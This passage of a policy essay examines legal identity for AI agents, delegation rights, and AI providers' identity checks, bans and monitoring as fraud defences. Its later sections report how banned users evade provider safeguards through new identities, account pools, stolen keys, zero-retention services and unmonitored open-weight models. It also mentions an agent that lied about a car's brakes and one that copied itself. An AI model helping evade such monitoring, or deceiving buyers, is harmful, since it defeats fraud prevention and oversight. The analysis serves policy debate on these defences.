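Congress could fill this gap with a default rule requiring the provider to repay the user when its agent exceeds a recorded limit or follows an outsider's hidden instructions. The provider could then recover the money from a platform that ignored the limit. Vague instructions would remain difficult, because a provider that had to repay users whenever they disliked a hotel its agent booked would make its agents check every detail with them.

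### Counting agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects everything an agent does to a human or a company, much as know-your-customer rules do for bank transfers. "Thick" identity distinguishes the agents themselves, so that the law can punish or reward the one that caused harm.

Their opening story shows why the second is hard. A man lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI visits him because his network has been using a defense contractor's network. It is unclear how many agents were involved, some of them no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

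Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate, and an act without one would have no legal effect. The agent in charge could give others limited permissions. Agents would have a reason to obey the law and choose trustworthy subordinates, because a lawsuit could take money and computing power they need for their goals.

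Thin identity is enough for most fraud committed through agents, because a human fraudster chose the goal. The certificate would also do very little to deter him. A supplier wants a valid certificate because it needs an enforceable contract, but a fraudster posing as a lonely engineer doesn't need a contract with his victims. If he used an A-corp, he could keep its account almost empty, leaving little for a victim who traced it to collect. Requiring a minimum balance or insurance would help, at some cost to honest owners.

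The A-corp seems more useful when no human intended the harm, as with the agent that lied about a car's brakes. The buyer could sue the A-corp, which would have its own assets. If an A-corp's agent accepted a false invoice and approved the payment with a valid certificate, the A-corp would presumably bear the loss, so liability would at least be clear.

### Who should be able to refuse an agent

*How to Count AIs* is about whom to hold responsible. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead ask who should decide whether an agent may use an account. They define a delegation right as a user's revocable and limited authority to let an automated proxy do what she may already do herself. The proxy acts under her identity and gains no access she lacks.

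They compare three arrangements. If the platform decides which agents get access, it can keep out dangerous ones, but it can also wait until a provider has spent money on an agent and then demand a large share of the gain. If the user decides, the platform loses that power, but the provider has little reason to prevent harm to other people. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets a safety standard and may refuse one that doesn't.

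Zhang and Xu divide the gain among user, provider and platform with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each party receives the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the three could join. Suppose an agent is worth $12 million if all three cooperate. If the user has a right to use it, she and the provider can obtain $9 million of that without the platform's help.

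| $ million | Platform decides | User decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without the platform's cooperation | 0 | 9 |
| User's share of the full 12 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Provider's share | 4 | 5.5 |
| Platform's share | 4 | 1 |

If the agent costs $5 million to build, the provider builds it only when the user decides. Suppose a precaution costs the provider $0.3 million and prevents $1 million in fraud losses to strangers. The provider won't adopt it voluntarily, because its profit would fall from $0.5 million to $0.2 million. A certification standard could require it, and the agent would still be worth building. But if certification cost $0.6 million, the provider would lose money and wouldn't build the agent.

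The paper also assigns different precautions to the three parties. The account holder states her preferences and monitors the agent. The provider works on reliability, authorization controls and compliance. The platform handles authentication, payment security and fraud detection. This division is sensible, but the provider and the platform will do their parts properly only if they bear some of the loss when they don't.

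Zhang and Xu favor more platform control where harm to third parties is large. By that logic, a platform should have more freedom to refuse agents that write to strangers than agents that buy groceries. The AI AGENT Act gives users the same basic right in both cases, although the FTC could set special terms for particular commercial settings.

### Fraudsters who register

A credential shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether that person is honest, just as an accurate call signature can belong to a fraudster. The draft's timetable makes this worse because it appears to let a provider start as soon as it has registered, based on its own statement, while the evaluation may take 180 days. By comparison, the dating-app studio reached thousands of people in two weeks.

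Supporters can reply that recording each provider's real owners would make a ban last longer, as it should for phone carriers, unless the owners paid someone else to register. The FTC could also limit how many strangers a new provider's agents may contact before the evaluation is complete. This limit would delay some honest startups, but shopping agents could work normally in the meantime.

The draft is also unclear about what a platform may cut off when an agent repeatedly facilitates fraud. If "agent" means the whole product, a million honest users could lose access because of a few fraudsters. If it means one user's copy, the fraudster can start another. This is the counting problem Arbel and colleagues describe, and the reference number in the credential would largely solve it for fraud. The platform could first block one customer's agents, and act against the provider only if the provider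 kept accepting fraudulent customers.

### Agents without a credential

A fraudster can avoid all this by omitting the credential. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how Comet works. Amazon can't refuse every visitor without a credential, because most of its human customers have none. The dating-app studio would not have needed a credential either, since it owned the apps.

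Still, a right of access could make a missing credential a better sign of fraud. Suppose 950 of 1,000 agents on a marketplace are honest and 50 are fraudulent. If the marketplace blocks every agent that identifies itself, no agent will use a credential, and the marketplace learns nothing from its absence. If identified agents get reliable access, perhaps 900 honest agents and 10 fraudulent ones will use it. About 1 percent of the identified agents would then be fraudulent, compared with 44 percent of the 90 unidentified ones.

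The marketplace would still have to find those 90 among its human visitors, and some people who use assistive software would look like agents, so it should not block everyone who seems automated. Asking users to confirm on their phones before a risky step, such as a payment to a new recipient, would do less harm. This would help against an outsider who has taken over an honest user's account, but it would not stop a fraudster using his own account, because he would confirm the step himself.

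### Small providers and rival platforms

Registration could also entrench the largest companies. The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before her homemade agent could use a platform's new interface. Self-attestation keeps the burden small but also makes registration weak evidence of honesty. Requirements should depend on what the agent can do. An audit is warranted for an agent that can move a stranger's savings but hardly for one that can spend $50 at one shop.

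Platforms might use security rules to exclude competitors. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). They often are, but an owner that also sells an agent may find risks in a rival's agent that it overlooks in its own.

The draft contains safeguards against this. A platform must charge fees in proportion to the cost and risk of giving access, and must give rival agents an interface equivalent to the one its own agent uses. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must explain why to the provider and report the refusal to the FTC, which would publish the report with sensitive details removed. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

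These rules would help a large provider more than a startup. The platform may keep the agent out while the provider fixes the problem, and the appeal clause sets no deadline for a decision. The FTC may restore access only if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. A small provider could run out of money before it won its appeal. A short deadline, with temporary access for low-risk tasks such as comparing prices, would protect small providers better without giving an unproven agent access to anyone's money.

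## Identity checks and monitoring by AI providers: errors, privacy and displacement

Senator Warner's draft lets an agent provider appeal when a platform refuses its agent, but gives the provider's customers no comparable right if the provider closes their accounts. AI companies already check identities, scan conversations and ban users under their own rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A legal duty to identify customers or look for fraud would probably build on these systems and extend their mistakes.

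### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Neither company asks every customer for identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to verify her identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. She needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, since the company may ask for a live selfie. Someone who verifies a business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may also check customers who show signs of reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

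OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for some of its products and models. Each person can verify only one account or organization. Someone who fails keeps her existing access, so a mistake harms her less than a ban would. But OpenAI won't override a result by hand or give details about individual decisions. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user who had passed the check before reported getting stuck in it later. OpenAI's rejection email referred him to support, but support told him it could not change the result.

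Some models are available only to approved users. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. According to Biometric Update, individuals who want its more permissive security models go through a government ID check and a review of other signals, such as the health of their device.

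Limiting access to vetted customers suits hacking tools, because few people need them. But a romance scammer needs only friendly conversation, which a provider can't restrict in this way. The equivalent for fraud would be to restrict an agent's actions, such as messaging thousands of strangers, until the provider knows who is responsible for the agent.

Both companies also use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. Anthropic also looks at account data to find networks of fake accounts, and tries to trace the accounts to one organization instead of banning them one at a time.

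### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts the company bans, appeals it receives and bans it reverses. The earlier figures in the table come from a previous edition.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
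| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many fraudsters Anthropic banned. Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and much of the increase may be due to resellers, who open accounts by the thousand.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. Either way, 42,000 is probably well below the number of honest people it banned, because some will have given up or opened an account with a competitor. If only one in four of them appealed and Anthropic corrected every mistake it saw, it wrongly banned 168,000 people, or about 1.5 percent of the total. Nobody outside the company can check that guess, but an independent review of a random sample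 of bans, including those nobody appealed, would give a much better estimate.

### Why most flags are wrong

As with card purchases, fraud is so rare that even an accurate screen flags mostly honest users. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them fraudulent. A screen catches 90 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest users. A second review then confirms 95 percent of the flagged fraudsters and clears 98 percent of the flagged honest users.

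| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share of accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Still flagged after the review | 8,550 | 1,998 | 81% |

If the provider banned everyone the screen flagged, it would ban 11 honest users for each fraudster. After the review, it would ban about one honest user for every four fraudsters. The review lets only 450 more fraudsters escape, but at ten minutes per account, reviewing 108,900 accounts would take 18,150 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people.

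The second review is this accurate only if it uses evidence the screen didn't have. In the dating-app case, rereading the conversation would have found nothing, but checking the studio's advertising would have shown that the studio promised real people. If the second review cleared only 80 percent of the honest users, 19,980 of them would still be on the list, and only 30 percent of the accounts left on it would be fraudulent.

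Requiring identification from everyone the screen flagged would cost less than investigating them, but it would test whether they can produce acceptable documents rather than whether they committed fraud. Suppose 95 percent of the flagged honest users pass, and 30 percent of the flagged fraudsters pass with bought or borrowed documents. If the provider banned everyone who failed, it would ban 6,300 fraudsters and 4,995 honest people, so 44 percent of its bans would be mistakes.

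Errors would also accumulate if the provider repeated the screen and review every month. If the mistakes fell on different people each time, it would wrongly ban about 24,000 honest users in a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya tested Claude Fable and reported in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the model's safeguards against hacking interrupted security professionals' routine work. A fraud classifier could similarly interrupt a bank employee who writes sample scam messages for staff training.

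### How sure a provider should be before it bans someone

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that an account is fraudulent, *L* the loss to victims if the provider leaves a fraudulent account open, and *W* the harm of banning an honest user. A ban does more good than harm if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

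Suppose a fraudster whose account stays open would take $2,000 from victims, and a wrongful ban would cost an honest user $500 in lost work. The threshold is 500 ÷ (500 + 2,000), so the provider should ban any account that is more than 20 percent likely to be fraudulent. If the account belongs to the bookkeeping app and a ban would cost its users $8,000, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

The formula requires the probability of fraud for each account. After the second review, that probability averages 81 percent across the flagged accounts, but some may be almost certainly fraudulent and others only slightly more likely than not. A provider that bans the whole group because the average is high will ban some people it should have left alone.

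A milder measure can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of fraud. Suppose the provider stops an agent from contacting new people for a day while someone investigates. This costs an honest user $20 and prevents half of the $2,000 loss a fraudster would cause. If an account is 20 percent likely to be fraudulent, the pause prevents an expected loss of $200 at an expected cost of $16, while a ban would only break even.

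Providers can also make bans less harmful. People whose consumer accounts Anthropic has banned for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data. This should let an honest user keep some of her work, but it isn't enough for a company whose product stops working because of a ban.

### Who fails an identity check

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, so their experience suggests who would have trouble with similar checks on AI accounts. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about one in five adults without a bank account said a lack of documents was one reason. Many were poor and lived in countries where official identification is hard to get.

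Migrants can fail a check even with valid papers. British law requires banks to refuse current accounts to people on a government list of those in the country unlawfully. In 2016 the official borders inspector examined a sample of refused applicants and found about one in ten should not have been on the list. A shared list of banned AI customers could contain similar errors, although it would be used to enforce fraud rules rather than immigration law. One provider's mistake would then affect a person's access to all the others.

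Banks have also dropped whole categories of small business because some customers might break the law. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer companies, citing the risk of money laundering. Many migrants used such companies to send money home, including to Somalia, which had hardly any banks. More recently, eight British banks told a parliamentary committee that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7 percent of those they held. The total includes closures for ordinary reasons, such as a business ceasing to trade, so it doesn't show how many honest firms lost accounts because of mistaken suspicion.

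The AI companies' document rules would exclude some of the same people. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driver's licenses, photocopies and temporary paper IDs. Someone who has lost her wallet may have only these for weeks. OpenAI explicitly accepts residence permits and employment authorization cards, which helps migrants who can't renew a passport from their home country. A self-employed plumber may have no business registration number because many countries don't require one.

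Losing an AI account is usually less serious than losing a bank account, since nobody's wages go into it and there are other providers. That could change as people rely more on agents for their work, or if all providers adopt the same checks. EU law gives legal residents, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic bank account, but there is no such right to an AI agent. A provider could offer limited service to people without identity documents, such as an agent that can draft a message but not send it to strangers.

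### Reading an agent's work

A provider that monitors an agent may see much more than the user's words. An agent that sorts a woman's email reads messages from her doctor, sister and employees, none of whom agreed to the provider's terms. The bookkeeping app's agent sees the names and debts of its users' customers.

Effective monitoring usually also requires storing some of this material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so scanning each exchange and immediately discarding it isn't enough. The dating-app case supports this.

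Many businesses use AI under a promise of zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms may need this to meet their confidentiality duties. As of late 2026, what a provider stores depends on the product and the customer.

| Service | How long the provider keeps conversations | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
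| Other Claude models through the developer interface | Not by default, though some features store data | Up to 2 years if the safety system flags them |
| Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers | Until the customer deletes them | Customers who host the agents themselves |
| OpenAI's developer interface | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs, for most features | Approved businesses can keep their content out of the logs |

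The first row comes from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the next two from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the last from OpenAI. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations even for customers who were promised zero retention.

The 30-day rule for Fable would have done little about the fraud that Anthropic has described. The rule applies to the company's most capable models, which can do the most damage in hacking or biology. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except in one case of copying a model's abilities. The dating-app studio used older or smaller models, which were good enough to keep conversations going with lonely people.

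Thirty days is also a short time to keep messages that may be evidence of fraud. If a victim of a romance scam realizes they were deceived three months after the first message, the provider may already have deleted the first two months of the conversation. A provider could keep less sensitive records, such as which account sent a message and when, for the 13 months that British victims have to claim from their bank, and delete the text much sooner. That would help an investigator find the account without preserving everything the user's agent had read.

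### Monitoring without reading

Both companies are trying to find patterns across conversations without letting their employees read them. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a business store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the business, whose staff decide what to do.

This works well when an employee, or a thief with a stolen password, misuses an honest business's account. It would be useless against a deployer like the dating-app studio, which would receive the warnings about its own fraud. Anthropic developed the system with large, regulated companies, which are much less likely to be fraudulent. But Anthropic also says that certain products built on Claude may extend zero retention to their own business customers, whom it may not know.

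OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that sends the provider a little more information. OpenAI learns the type and severity of the suspected activity, which may be enough to close an account, but its staff can't see the conversation. A customer who thinks the system made a mistake can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material.

Automated monitoring protects honest customers' privacy until the software wrongly flags one of them. A wrongly flagged law firm, for example, may have to choose between revealing a client's documents and losing its account. An outside reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could examine the disputed material instead, though this would cost more and take longer.

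Fraudsters also benefit from privacy promises. According to Anthropic, the platform that gave virus researchers covert access to AI models used a zero-retention service to hide what the researchers were doing. A law banning zero retention would prevent this kind of concealment, but it would also take the service away from every hospital that uses it properly. Businesses already have to apply for zero retention, so it makes more sense to check who they are before granting it.

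### Where banned users go

After Anthropic banned the operator of the virus researchers' platform, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary Claude subscriptions registered to new identities. In another case, Anthropic found that the Chinese company Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Most fraudsters lack Alibaba's resources, but they can rent access from the same kinds of resellers.

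Identity checks don't catch the use of stolen API keys, because the keys belong to genuine customers. An API key is a code that lets a company's software use a model at the company's expense. Hackers who stole one used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. A sudden change in the account's activity might have revealed the theft, which is a good argument for monitoring. The right response would be to replace the key, since banning the account would punish the victim.

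Resellers also have many customers who aren't fraudsters. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 research papers that had used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services aren't available. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

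The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of these services, and 11 failed a test of whether they were the models the seller claimed. On a set of medical questions, one of Google's models scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. So a fraudster who buys "Claude" from a reseller may get a worse model, and a victim or a bank can't rely on the reseller's label to work out which AI company to notify.

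Providers can make it harder to resell access to their models, but that would also cut off researchers who have no official way to use them. Providers might offer those researchers verified access where the law permits it.

Fraudsters can also leave monitored services by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own or rented computers. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning him didn't affect it. A scammer could likewise use a monitored model to build his software and an unmonitored one to talk to victims.

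He wouldn't need the newest model either. The agent that Gressel and colleagues tested on volunteers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and by late 2026 downloadable models were well beyond it. The hardware and skill needed to run one may stop a lone scammer, but probably not a company that can build 20 dating apps.

### Can higher costs still reduce fraud?

The best reply to these objections is that a check can be worthwhile even if fraudsters can get around it. A fraudster who has to buy a new identity, learn new software or accept a worse model earns less, so some frauds stop being profitable.

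The checks that most websites now use add almost nothing to the cost of creating a fake account. Many sites text a code to confirm that a new user has a phone. Researchers at Cambridge tracked the prices of services that receive these codes for fake accounts, and one researcher called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). A code cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, according to Euronews (2025).

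Prices for fake accounts were much higher in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. This is good evidence that identity rules make fake accounts more expensive. It doesn't show that people in those countries lose less to fraud, because a scammer who targets Australians can often use an account verified in another country.

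Fraudsters also spread the cost of a phone number by using it for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the saving from published prices for fake Google accounts. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents, and each account's other needs, such as an email address, cost about half a cent. An account therefore cost at most about 43 cents with its own SIM card, or about 9 cents if five accounts shared one. OpenAI's rule that a person can verify only one account prevents such sharing, but it inconveniences an honest consultant who runs two companies.

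Suppose a usable stolen identity costs $30 and a fraudster earns $20 from an account before the provider closes it. If he can use the identity for five accounts, he pays $6 for each and makes a profit. If he can use it only once, he loses $10 on every account and has a reason to quit. But the $30 would hardly deter someone who expects to take $8,000 from a single victim.

The dating apps show that the speed of detection also matters. Suppose the studio had needed one verified account for every 50 users, or 500 accounts for its 25,000 users. At $30 each, the identities would have cost $15,000, or 60 cents per user, which the studio could easily have recovered by selling coins. If Anthropic had found and closed every account within a day, the studio would have spent $15,000 each day, or $210,000 over two weeks. At $8.40 per user, the business might no longer have been worth running.

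There is some evidence that obstacles change what people do. Advertiser verification reduced scam ads in Meta's own tests. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. This case involved copying a model rather than fraud, but it shows how a safeguard can work on one model and move the problem to another. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that its identity checks reduced fraud losses.

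On the earlier figures, bans would be worthwhile if they prevented just 9 percent of the losses, even if the other 91 percent happened through another provider or a downloaded model. The 8,550 fraudsters still flagged after the second review would each take $2,000 from victims, or $17.1 million in total. Wrongly banning 1,998 honest users costs about $1 million at $500 each, and the review costs about $0.5 million if reviewers earn $30 an hour.

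That calculation assumes that honest users don't mind the monitoring. If each of the 9.99 million honest users would pay $1 a year to avoid it, the total cost rises to about $11.5 million, and the bans must prevent 67 percent of the losses to be worthwhile. That seems unlikely with so much displacement. If the provider closely monitored only the one account in ten whose agent writes to strangers or pays new recipients, the privacy cost would fall to about $1 million. If nearly all the fraudsters were in that group, the bans would then need to prevent only about 15 percent of the losses.
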